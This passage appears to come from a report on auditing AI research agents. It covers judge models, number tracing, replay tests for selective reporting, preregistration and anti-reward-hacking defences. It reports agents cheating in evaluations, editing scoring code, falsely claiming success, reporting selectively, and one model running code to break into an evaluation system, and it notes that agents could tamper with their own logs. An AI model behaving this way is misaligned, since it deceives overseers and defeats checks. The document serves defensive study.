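The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had ruled cheating, along with 13 others. If all 13 were false alarms, only 43% of its flags would be correct, but the auditors ruled on only two kinds of violation and the method covers more. For example, it counted four rule-breaking acts by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. In three of them, the agent repeated one training recipe with different seeds and kept the best result, a form of selective testing that the auditors had not ruled on.

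Some of the 13 may still be mistakes. On every test except BFCL, the number of rule-breaking acts equals the number of flagged runs, so each of those runs was flagged for a single act. This applies to at least ten of the 13, and one wrong answer from the AI judge would have been enough to flag each of them. The runs that the auditors ruled cheating had a median of three such acts. Auditors using a method like this should read the quoted passage before acting on a flag that rests on one act. Checking one quotation takes a person a few minutes, even though judging a run took a median of 652 calls to the AI judge.

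### Judging whole papers in Into the Unknown

The AI judge in Open-Endedness Bench only answers narrow questions about quoted passages. *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark in which nine agents wrote 135 follow-up papers, uses GPT-6 Astra as a judge with a wider task. The model reads each paper together with the agent's code and logs and answers a list of questions written for that research problem. The integrity questions include whether each reported number can be traced to a log and whether the paper describes what the code does. The judge answers the whole list four times, and a paper passes a question if at least three of the four answers are favourable.

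A paper passes only if it passes every integrity question, and Welleck reports that 21 did. If the pass mark had been 90% of the questions, 31 would have passed. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of the 21, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, and the other six agents wrote none. Of the 114 papers that failed, 90 didn't match their code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent hadn't done. Many had more than one of these problems.

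Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined the judge's individual answers and found that papers failed 52% of the questions about whether the paper matched the code and 38% of those about tracing numbers, but only 5% of those about selective reporting. Typically, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the log showed 320, or ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The 5% could mean that these agents seldom reported selectively, or that the judge seldom noticed when they did, since selection was the fault that Luo and colleagues' detector missed most often, with or without logs.

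When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers, the second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12 and the official judge passed six. The judges disagreed on eight papers, seven of which only Claude Opus 5.5 passed. Nobody has settled which judge was right about those eight. Each judge was consistent with itself, and the official one gave the same answer all four times on 90% of the questions. An auditor therefore can't establish that a verdict is right by rerunning the same judge.

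The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance. Both judges rated the papers by OpenAI's agents highest, so the comparison between companies depended less on the choice of judge than the pass rates did.

### Tracing a number to the run it came from

Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers came from the wrong place. People checked 256 numbers against the agents' files and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 came from the wrong place and six didn't appear as results anywhere. The 81% estimate corrects for the researchers having sampled some kinds of number more heavily than others.

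| What the paper reported | What the number really was |
|---|---|
| The new method's error, 0.045 | A standard deviation from a different run |
| The new method's accuracy measure, 0.9992 | The result of the method it was supposed to beat |
| An average over three seeds | The result of one seed |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| A model's result, 0.1000 | A configuration setting |

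A plain search of the files for each reported value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. It also accepted 88% of numbers that the researchers had made wrong by changing the last digits, because an agent's files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker therefore looks at the words around a number. Let C be the set of words near the number in the paper, and E the set of words that label a matching number in a result file. The checker computes

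score = (words in both C and E) / √(distinct words in C and E together × words in C)

Suppose a report gives the new classifier's accuracy on Dutch messages as 80.3%, and C consists of "new", "classifier", "Dutch" and "accuracy". If 0.803 appears in a file under exactly these four words, the score is 1. If it appears only under "old", "classifier", "English" and "accuracy", the two sets of words share two of their six distinct words, and the score is 2/√(6 × 4), or about 0.41.

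The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the scores of up to ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If a decoy fits the files equally well, the match may be a coincidence. The threshold looks low because real passages contain many more words, which lowers the scores. Even so, the Dutch example shows how a number from a closely related experiment could be wrongly certified.

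Human readers found that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92%) were properly supported. But it certified only about 23% of all results, and 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in the other were also traceable. It often failed on sentences that report several results at once. A certificate is therefore good evidence of where a number came from, but a missing certificate is little evidence that a number can't be traced.

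Claude Opus 5.5, given the same passages and candidate sources as the human readers, was better at recognising supported numbers and worse at rejecting misplaced ones. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. On the claims kept for comparing the methods, the model and the checker both accepted 52 numbers, 51 of them correctly. An auditor can let numbers that both accept pass and spend the time on the rest.

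The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% in the other seven agents' papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute this gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, because the checker seemed to recognise about half of the traceable numbers in their labelled sample whichever agent had written them. But traceability can't fully explain the gap, because a checker that recognised only half of the traceable numbers could hardly have certified 76% of all the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers. It probably works better on GPT-6 Astra's files, perhaps because their labels are clearer.

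None of these checks shows whether a reported number was chosen fairly. In the invented case, the reported accuracy of 81.9% comes from a real run of the right classifier on the right test, so the checker would be correct to certify it. But it is the best result from twelve seeds that average 80.1%, and the auditor needs the list of runs to see that.

An agent can make tracing easier by recording its sources as it writes. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a research system that tags each sentence containing a number with the log line the number came from. A program then compares the two. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numbers matched, and most of the mismatches were the program's errors, such as reading the "80GB" in a chip's name as a result. However, the program accepts any difference of up to 5% of the value. An accuracy of 81.9% would match a log line of 80.1%, so the check could miss a paper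 that reported its best seed instead of the average. The program also compares only the numbers, so a tag pointing to the wrong line would pass if that line had a similar value.

### What logs leave out

The UK institute, AISI, also uses an AI model to review agents' logs. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a post from July 2026, it reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its hacking tests. It calls its figures lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss cases, even though the institute tested the monitor against examples that people had found.

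An auditor can't fill the gap by asking the agent. The models in AISI's tests didn't reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also unreliable. Many gave no sign of considering whether an action was cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it took the action, because it decides how much to write at each step. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Auditors should therefore judge an agent mainly by its actions. AISI says it can often detect cheating by combining the monitor with human review, but warns that both may become less effective as models improve.

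Some actions never reach the log. Open-Endedness Bench missed one of the 11 cheating runs because the script that prepared the training data wasn't in the record. When an agent's notes are missing, nobody can tell whether it failed to think about a result or just didn't write its thoughts down. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.08 out of 1 for experiment quality, and Shi and colleagues say that models whose reasoning is missing from the log score low on this measure. Records from outside the log can help. In an AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a security alert revealed that a model had run code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system.

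An agent may also be able to change the evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker relies on result files that the agents wrote, so an invented number saved under a sensible label would pass. Luo and colleagues edited logs to match the faults they had planted, and an agent with access to its own log could edit it to hide a fault. The auditor should get the log from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent's own folder, and preferably in a form the agent can add to but not alter.

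Finally, an auditor can miss experiments that never ran by taking the list of expected runs from the agent's code or summary. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 made this mistake when checking its own work. It planned to test four methods at two settings, but the program it wrote to start the experiments included them at only one. It then wrote a second program to check that everything had finished, using the first program's list of experiments. The second program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent kept relying on it in later reviews. Welleck and the other researchers found lenient self-checking of this general kind in 58 of the 64 logs they read closely. An auditor's list of expected runs therefore has to come from the original plan or the company's instructions.

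## Re-running the evaluation to test for selection

An agent that can edit its log can hide a run, but it can't control the results when someone else repeats the experiment. The auditor has to change something, because an exact repeat will only confirm the reported scores. New seeds show how much of a score is luck, and new benchmarks show whether the reported benchmarks are typical. If the auditor can also restart the agent, giving it different data shows whether its choices depend on the results.

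### Measuring the noise first

In the invented case, suppose the auditor has the training code but no log, and so doesn't know that the agent trained its classifier under twelve seeds and reported the best score, 81.9%. The auditor trains the new classifier with ten new seeds and the old one with another ten. The new one averages 80.1% and the old one 80.0%, and in both cases the scores have a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is

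1.1 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.49 points

The new classifier's gain is therefore 0.1 points, give or take about one point, not the 1.9 points the report implies. The 20 training runs take two GPU-hours each, or 40 in total, which is more than the 31 the agent used during the whole night.

Re-running the evaluation corrects the score but doesn't prove that the agent selected the one it reported. Allowing for the uncertainty in the auditor's ten runs, an honest agent that trained the new classifier once would score 81.9% or more about 8% of the time. New seeds remove the effect of luck in training, but not any gain the agent made by adjusting its method to suit the test messages, so the auditor should use new messages too.

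Good research agents measure noise for the same reason. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, describes 153 runs by agents in the nanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed error level (a validation loss of 3.28) in as few training steps as possible. In earlier runs, some agents had exploited the freedom to choose how many results went into the statistical test. Prime Intellect therefore required every record claim to come from eight training runs on seeds that the agent couldn't change, with an average loss below 3.27859. A method that only just reaches 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts.

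That margin implies a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.0013. Over 40% of the time, two training runs of the same method would then differ by more than the margin, so an agent that tries each idea once will often keep the wrong one. The instructions gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated among the best results. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one seed, while stronger ones repeated borderline results on three seeds.

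In 42 runs, the agent also found that the same code with the same seed doesn't give exactly the same loss, because the chips don't always do calculations the same way. An auditor who repeats a run should therefore expect a small mismatch, and can measure its size by repeating the run several times. This noise is much smaller than the noise between seeds, so comparing two methods on the same seed can reveal differences that would otherwise take many more runs to detect.

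The agents' results also vary from run to run. After 24 hours of work, two runs of the same model with the same software were typically about 54 steps apart. The listed runs of Fable 5 and Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart at that point, at 3,010 and 3,045. Most of the listed runs are also the best of at least three, because Prime Intellect compared the runs after about a day and continued only the most promising. It discloses this and gives the cost of computing as the reason.

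An auditor who asks an AI model whether repeat runs exist should check the answer. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude Code reported that its rival Codex had not verified any results under several seeds during one phase. Codex had done so, but Claude Code had missed the files because their names ended in "seed1234" or "seed2" instead of "s1" or "s2".

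### Comparing the reported benchmarks with fresh ones

New seeds can't reveal a biased choice of benchmarks. For that, Komiyama and Maehara propose the inspector mentioned earlier, who tests the new system on datasets that the reporter didn't choose and compares the two averages. Suppose that the reporter publishes N_P improvements with average m_P and that the inspector measures N_I more with average m_I. If each improvement has a standard deviation of 1, the test statistic is

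Z = (m_P − m_I) / √(1/N_P + 1/N_I)

If the reporter chose fairly, Z follows a standard normal distribution, so the p-value is the probability that a standard normal draw is at least as large as Z. The test assumes that the improvements are normally distributed and that the inspector draws at random from the same population of datasets as the reporter.

In the invented case, the agent's four benchmarks show an average improvement of 1.33 standard deviations, which is what the best four of 20 give on average when nothing has improved. The auditor builds 16 new benchmarks from other months and product lines and finds an average improvement of 0. Then

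Z = (1.33 − 0) / √(1/4 + 1/16) = 1.33 / 0.559 ≈ 2.38

and the p-value is about 0.009. A fair choice of four benchmarks would rarely look this much better than the fresh ones. The auditor didn't need to know how many benchmarks the agent had tried, which the conservative p-value described earlier requires.

Using four fresh benchmarks would raise Z to 1.88, but even an unlimited number couldn't raise it above 2.66, because the average of the four reported results would still be uncertain.

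The test shows whether a report exaggerates, but not whether the system improved. If the new classifier were better by one standard deviation everywhere, the agent's best four results would average 2.33, the fresh ones would average 1, and Z would again be 2.38. The auditor should estimate the true improvement from the fresh results alone. Here they average 0 with a standard error of 0.25, so an improvement of more than about half a standard deviation is unlikely.

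The auditor will usually have to estimate the standard deviation from the results. The statistic is then

t = (m_P − m_I) / (s × √(1/N_P + 1/N_I))

where s² is the weighted average of the variances in the two samples, and the p-value comes from Student's t distribution with N_P + N_I − 2 degrees of freedom. (The formula in Komiyama and Maehara divides by s², which must be a misprint.) With s = 1, the p-value in the example rises to about 0.014. Selection also distorts s, because hand-picked results tend to be more alike than a random sample.

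To demonstrate the test, Komiyama and Maehara compared two standard classification methods on 66 public datasets. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did better on average than the simpler logistic regression. A reporter who wanted to show the opposite could pick the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression and get a p-value of about 0.0026. The inspector then drew five datasets at random from the 66 and repeated this 1,000 times. The test detected the bias at the 0.05 level in 959 of the trials.

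Choosing the best five of 66 is extreme, and the test is less likely to catch a reporter who drops only a few bad results. Komiyama and Maehara therefore suggest requiring reporters to show an improvement significantly above some minimum, so that any false claim that meets the requirement is large enough to detect. The minimum can be smaller when the reporter publishes more datasets, but honest reporters with small improvements will fail to reach it.

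A significant result doesn't show that the agent looked at the scores before choosing. A fresh sample from all languages would make an honest report about German messages look biased, so the auditor has to draw the fresh benchmarks from the population the claim covers.

### When there are no more benchmarks to draw

Often no larger population of benchmarks exists. If the company has only its original 20, the auditor can run the 16 that the agent left out. The comparison is valid because these 16 would be a fair sample if the agent had chosen at random, which is the hypothesis under test. Z is now about 2.98, with a p-value of about 0.0015. But if the agent took the best four, the remaining 16 average about −0.33, which understates the true improvement, so the auditor should estimate it from all 20.

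The auditor can also count the possible selections, which avoids assuming a normal distribution. Four benchmarks chosen at random from 20 will be the best four once in 4,845 times. With only six benchmarks, the chance is one in 15, or 6.7%, so no comparison of this kind could reach the usual 5% significance level. In that case, the auditor should skip the test and report all six results.

An auditor can test whether the improvement was luck by collecting new messages for the four reported benchmarks and checking whether it disappears. If it remains, the classifier is better on those four benchmarks, but the auditor still doesn't know whether it is better on the other 16.

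### Replaying the agent on different data

An agent that analyses data can choose among outcomes, groups of people and statistical models, and it may be impossible to list every analysis it could have reported. Gunsilius and colleagues avoid the need for a list by running the agent again. Their method relies on a coding agent's ability to start afresh with no memory of the first run, and on the program it leaves behind, which repeats its final analysis.

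1. Draw many random subsamples of the original data and run the agent's final program on each. This is cheap because the program only repeats the analysis and doesn't search for one.
2. Sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is no higher than the one the agent reported, and unfavourable ones.
3. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one subsample. Repeat this for many subsamples of both kinds.
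4. Ask each copy to state the statistical model and hypothesis it chose. Then show it the original agent's choice and ask whether the two are the same.

If the copies choose the original analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the choice didn't depend on how favourable the result was. If they choose it mainly on the favourable ones, the reported p-value is too low.

The size of the correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let u be the reported p-value. A reader needs the probability of a p-value as low as u when there is no effect and the agent has chosen this analysis:

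Pr(p ≤ u | chosen) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen)

For a valid test with no effect, Pr(p ≤ u) is simply u. The corrected p-value is therefore

corrected p = u × λ, where λ = Pr(chosen | p ≤ u) / Pr(chosen)

Gunsilius and colleagues call λ the selection multiplier. To estimate it, let a₁ be the share of copies that choose the analysis on favourable subsamples and a₀ the share on unfavourable ones. With no effect, a favourable result would come up with probability u, so

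λ = a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

The weights u and 1 − u are needed because the auditor deliberately runs far more favourable subsamples than chance would produce.

In one application, GPT-6 Luna studied immigration and support for the welfare state and reported a result with p = 0.0123. Its copies chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, so a₁ is 0.158 and a₀ is 0.064. The formula gives a multiplier of λ ≈ 2.42, which raises the p-value to about 0.030. The agent had selected its result, but it was still significant at the 0.05 level. With the same multiplier, a reported p-value of 0.03 would rise to about 0.07 and no longer be significant.

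In the extreme case, copies choose the analysis only when it looks favourable, so a₀ is 0 and the corrected p-value is 1, whatever the agent reported.

The copies must not be able to tell that their data are unusual. In early trials, agents noticed that the sample size didn't match the description of the data and spent time trying to explain the difference. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore changed the description to match each subsample. They also drew each subsample without replacement, because duplicated records could affect an agent's choices.

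They checked the method on cases with known answers. They gave GPT-6 Luna a menu of 108 analyses and a rule for choosing among them, then compared the estimates from the replays with exact calculations. When the rule was to report one named analysis whatever its result, the multiplier was 1.00 and the p-value stayed at 0.026. Under a second rule, GPT-6 Luna was to report that analysis only if its result was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative. The corrected p-value then rose to 0.366, close to the exact value of 0.350.

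### What agents reported when there was nothing to find

To measure false alarms, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, measured six and twelve months later. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was. An analysis fixed in advance would give a significant result in about 5% of trials.

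| Agent | Usable reports | Lead finding was significant | Of these, applied a correction for multiple tests | Of these, said in the opening that the finding fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 99 | 98% | 58% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 88% | 100% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74% | 100% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 54% | 96% | 54% |

The last column matters for judging the agents' honesty. The two Claude models often led with a significant result but immediately warned that it didn't survive a correction or was consistent with chance. The warning would have kept a reader of the whole opening from being misled, but not someone who copied only the p-value into a table. GPT-6 Luna almost never gave such a warning.

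After replays, GPT-6 Luna's false alarms fell from 98% to 5.1% in simulated trials, and from 97% to 5.9% on data from three published experiments, altered so that the treatment had no effect. The final rates are approximate because each rests on only about five or six false alarms. Part of the fall also occurred because the method treats a finding as not significant when it can't estimate the multiplier. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials, where none of the copies chose the original analysis again.

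An agent's statements about its own restraint are a poor guide to its behaviour. In the immigration study, GPT-6 Luna first limited itself to six outcomes. After running the first regression, it described the others as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then chose the outcome with "the clearest negative estimate". The client in the prompt was a pro-immigration think tank, so the agent chose the result for its strength, not to suit the client's politics.

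Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the opposite pattern on data from David Card and Alan Krueger's well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs. The prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding, and the agent declined the request in about 97% of replays. Its copies chose the original analysis on 90.2% of favourable subsamples and 90.4% of unfavourable ones, so the multiplier was 1.00. Three OpenAI models had multipliers from 1.72 to 1.98 on the same task. Sonnet sometimes recognised the study, but disguising the data barely changed its multiplier. Yet the same model led with a significant finding in 74% of the trials with no effects, so an auditor can't assume that a clean result on one task will hold on another.

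### Why the agents' own corrections were not enough

Many of these agents tried to account for their search by correcting for multiple tests. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. It works if the analyst fixes the list of tests before seeing the data and includes every analysis they might report. The agents instead counted only the tests they ran, and different data would have led them to run others.

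On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 tests. Correcting for them raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. When the model repeated the work on subsamples, its count ranged from 6 to 194. In 25% to 36% of these repeat runs, it chose an analysis that wasn't among the original 26, so the original list was too short for the correction to be valid. The replay method, which corrects only for how much the choice of analysis depended on the result, gave a p-value of 0.053.

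The agents also rarely included the correction in their main result. In the trials with no effects, no agent returned the corrected p-value as the p-value of its chosen finding. Only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected p-value in the opening. An auditor should therefore look for a correction in the full text, but shouldn't assume that it fixes the main result.

### The cost of replays and the limits of the method

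Repeating an agent's whole search takes much more compute than checking its final result. The earlier speedrun experiment by Prime Intellect used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips for 10,000 training runs, or 1.4 hours per run. At that rate, running the winning method eight more times would take about 11 hours, but repeating the whole search once would take another 14,000 hours.

For the minimum-wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues replayed GPT-6 Luna 3,000 times. That is practical when each replay only fits a few regressions. In the invented case, each replay would take a night of training and about 31 GPU-hours, so even 240 replays would take about 7,440 GPU-hours. The auditor could instead replay only the last step by giving fresh copies of the agent a table of finished scores, changing which benchmarks look good, and asking for a report. Luo and colleagues did something similar when they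 reversed the test scores of finished experiments. This would reveal selection at the reporting stage but not during training.

New data, where they exist, are usually a better use of the money than replays. Gunsilius and colleagues ran further simulations in which the job programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points. A test fixed in advance detected this effect 79% of the time, and the replay method confirmed a finding 49% of the time. Running the agent's chosen analysis on a new dataset, without any replays, gave a significant result 68% of the time. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 99%, 88% and 98%, in the same order.

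An auditor learns little from replaying an agent whose choices vary widely. In the simulated trials, the copies chose the original analysis on only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones. At 0.3%, even 400 replays yield only about one match, so the estimate of λ depends heavily on whether that match turns up. A narrower prompt makes matches more common. An agent may also behave differently on a small subsample than on the full data, and more replays can't fix that. If a weak pattern guided its choice of analysis, that pattern may vanish in a subsample, and the multiplier may then be too low.

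The method also requires the auditor to trust each copy of the agent to describe its analysis truthfully and judge correctly whether it matches the original. For the minimum-wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues had a stronger model check GPT-6 Luna's matches. An auditor who suspects deception should compare the programs as well as the descriptions.

A replay is informative only if the auditor can restore the original agent, including its model version, tools, settings and saved notes. Newer versions can behave quite differently. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues that planted beliefs about immigration in agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original experiment, 59% of the accepted results were significant in the direction of the planted belief, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. If the provider has withdrawn the old model,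 a clean replay with its successor is not evidence about the original report.

Finally, the method can miss selection by people, because it treats the prompt as fixed before anyone saw the data. If an employee read the first result, asked the agent to try again without the older customers, and kept the second report, a replay from the second prompt would miss the employee's choice. The method would also miss the selection if a company ran the agent five times and published the best report, because each replay reproduces a single session.

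## Setting up an evaluation whose choices the system cannot bend

An auditor has to reconstruct the choices an agent made. A company can spare the auditor much of that work by making the choices itself before the next run. Suppose the company in the invented case wants another attempt at its message classifier, this time with a report that an outsider could believe.

### Fixing the plan before the first score

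Preregistration means recording the hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. It has long been standard for clinical trials, and psychologists adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This would fit with registration reducing selection, though researchers who register may also differ in other ways.

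Vaccaro proposes preregistering experiments whose subjects are AI agents, and lists 31 choices that a researcher could adjust after seeing results. The choices fall into seven groups: the model, its tools and surroundings, the prompt, the experimental design, the handling of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Some are easy to overlook, such as the token limit, the order of the instructions, and what to do when a model refuses to answer.

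To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards a number mentioned earlier. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers into 2,430 versions of the experiment. On the index she used, people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, while the models' results ranged from below zero, an effect in the wrong direction, to above 1. Part of that spread is probably chance, since each version used a single question, but a researcher could have picked a defensible version to support almost any conclusion.

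Vaccaro wrote for people who experiment on agents. A company whose agent runs the evaluation faces similar choices, and its plan for the classifier could look like this:

| Choice | Entry in the plan | Distortion it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | All 20, each used whole | Reporting the best four |
| Metric | Accuracy over all messages, and for each language with at least 1,000 messages | Switching metrics, or hiding losses in an average |
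| Runs | Five seeds for each classifier, drawn by the company, with the averages reported | Reporting the luckiest seed |
| Stopping rule | End development after 30 GPU-hours, whatever the scores | Stopping on a good result |
| Exclusions | Repeat a run only if the machine failed, and count other crashes as failures | Dropping bad runs |
| Regressions | Run the original 200 tests on the old and new code | Skipping or deleting failing tests |
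| Decision | Claim an improvement only if the average gain exceeds twice its standard error | Loosening the standard afterwards |

The main drawback is computing time. Five final runs of each classifier take 20 GPU-hours. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.70 points, so the measured gain must exceed 1.4 points to pass. A real gain of one point would pass only about 29% of the time. Using ten seeds for each classifier would take 40 GPU-hours and raise that chance to about half.

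Preregistration fails if someone searches for a good result first and then registers the setup that produced it. In Vaccaro's template, researchers therefore report any pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried, and state that data collection hasn't begun. A dishonest researcher can lie about both. A company has more control over an agent, because it can store the plan before giving the agent access to the benchmarks.

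Some economists argue that registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments need registration more, because they make it so easy to search for a favourable version. That seems right for results that people will rely on, but a company gains little by registering every quick check an agent makes while debugging.

A vague plan is almost as bad as none. "Evaluate on representative benchmarks" would let the agent pick any of the 4,845 sets of four benchmarks. The company can check its plan by giving it to two people separately and asking which commands they would run. If their answers differ, the plan still leaves the agent a choice.

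### Changing the plan openly

When something unexpected happens, a rule against all changes to the plan would force the company to report results that it knows are wrong. For surprises that researchers can foresee, Vaccaro's template lets them register a decision rule. For example, if accuracy in a pilot is below 20%, they will give the model 500 more tokens of context, and if it is above 90%, they will use harder questions from a reserve set. The company could similarly decide to use any benchmark on which the old classifier scores above 98% only to check for regressions.

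Each unforeseen change needs a dated entry that gives the change, the reason and the scores the agent had already seen. Suppose the agent's new classifier does badly on a benchmark, and the agent then finds that 5% of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Correcting them is reasonable, but the agent should correct every wrong label, not only those that counted against its classifier. The report should then give both classifiers' scores with the old labels and with the corrected ones.

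Since an agent can produce a plausible reason for almost any change to the plan, a person who hasn't seen the scores should approve each one. Waiting for approval causes some delay. If changes become so frequent that little of the plan remains, approval stops working as a safeguard, and the company should call the result exploratory and confirm it with a new plan and new data.

### Keeping the scoring code and test data out of reach

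A plan gives no protection if the agent can edit the program that computes its score. Atinafu and Cohen built RewardHackingAgents to measure how well two defences work against such edits and against leaked test data. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of a small project with a training script, an evaluation script and data. The agent can propose edits to any file. One defence computes the score with an untouched copy of the scoring code kept outside the project. The other blocks access to the test files during training.

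The three tasks were predicting credit risk, recognising images and judging the sentiment of short texts. Atinafu and Cohen first ran scripted attacks, 120 for each of two language models under each set-up:

| Set-up | Changing the score | Training on test data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Always worked | Always worked |
| Outside scorer | Never worked | Always worked |
| Test files blocked | Always worked | Never worked |
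| Both defences | Never worked | Never worked |

The attacks followed a script, so these results confirm that each defence works and that neither can replace the other. They don't show how often an agent would attack on its own.

Atinafu and Cohen ran agents whose prompt asked them only to improve the metric. The agents edited the evaluation code in half of the runs and never read the test files during training. The editing rate was the same for both language models, and each of two agent designs accounted for half of the runs, so perhaps one design edited the code every time and the other never did. The language models were small and old, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

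The outside scorer raised the median running time by 25% to 31% in these runs, while blocking the test files alone added a few percent. With agents that changed nothing, both defences together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations and checks that an active agent triggers.

The file block works inside the training process, so it can miss a file that a separate program reads. A company should therefore keep its test data under another user account or on another machine. Neither defence prevents an agent from choosing among correctly computed scores.

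CAISI recommends adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, such as tests with different values from the visible ones. These can expose answers written specially for a test. CAISI also limits internet access. Its coding evaluations now run offline, while agents in its hacking evaluations may install software and visit approved sites. However, limits that block legitimate methods will make an agent look less able than it is.

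The company should also hold back some new messages for one final measurement, which protects against adaptive reuse of test sets. These messages have to be labelled but can't be used to train the classifier. The protection can fail if the company dislikes the result, asks the agent to try again, and tests the next version on the same messages. Those messages have then become a validation set, and the company needs new ones for the final measurement.

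### Letting the harness report the failures

The harness, the software that runs the agent, already records which jobs started and what the scorer returned. It can produce the results table itself, including crashes, timeouts and failed tests, and leave only the commentary to the agent. The agent then can't drop a bad run from the table, though its commentary may still mislead someone who reads nothing else.

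An early experiment shows why an agent's own claim of success isn't enough. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, gave agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small machine-learning tasks. In the first set-up, prompts told the agents to criticise their own work, but no program checked it. The agents claimed success on all eight tasks, but the records in MLflow, a program that tracks training runs, confirmed none of these claims.

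EviBound adds two checks. Before a task starts, three agents must approve a list of the evidence that would prove success, including a run number, named files and any required metrics with their allowed ranges. They reject lists with placeholders such as "TBD". After the task, a program checks that the run exists and finished, the files are there and any required metrics are in range. With both checks, the program confirmed seven of eight tasks, and the agents blocked the other before it started. Total running time rose from 24 to 26 minutes.

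The contrast between zero and seven overstates what the checks achieved. The agents in the first set-up didn't have to use MLflow, so a task they had completed but not recorded would also have counted as a false claim. When Chen used only the later check, two tasks failed it, so it stopped both claims without the earlier check. The earlier check mainly saved the time spent on those runs. Chen also ran each set-up only once, and the paper's tables give both five and six as the number of tasks that passed with the later check alone.

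EviBound checks one run at a time, so an agent that ran twelve seeds and submitted only the luckiest would pass. A false accuracy would also pass if the agent's own code logged it to MLflow and it fell within the allowed range. The harness should therefore take its scores from the outside scorer and list every run.

### Releasing scores in steps

An agent needs some feedback while it works, but every score it sees reveals something about the test answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, limit this by releasing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a set margin. They describe the method in terms of error rates. In terms of accuracy, it works like this:

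1. Choose a step η, for example one percentage point.
2. Score each submission in private.
3. If the score is more than η above the best released score, round it to the nearest multiple of η and release it.
4. Otherwise, release the previous best score again.

With a step of one point, six submissions could go as follows:

| Submission | Private score | Score needed | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
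| 1 | 80.2% | Any | 80% |
| 2 | 80.7% | Above 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 79.1% | Above 81% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.3% | Above 81% | 81% |
| 5 | 81.9% | Above 82% | 81% |
| 6 | 82.4% | Above 82% | 82% |

The agent can't tell that its second submission did better than its third. Its fifth submission has the same score as the lucky seed in the invented case, but the agent sees no improvement, so it has no reason to prefer that submission.

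The Ladder also weakens the coin-flip attack described earlier, in which an agent submits 101 random lists of answers and combines the better ones. Even if the Ladder required no minimum margin of improvement, random lists would set a new record only about five times on average, so the agent would learn little from the other 96. Blum and Hardt simulated an attack of this kind on 4,000 random labels. A leaderboard that released every score became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error was no larger than expected by chance when picking the best of that many random submissions.

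They also prove a guarantee. Let the error be the gap between the released score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far. After k submissions on n test items,

Pr(error > ε + η) ≤ exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) ln(4k/η) + 1)

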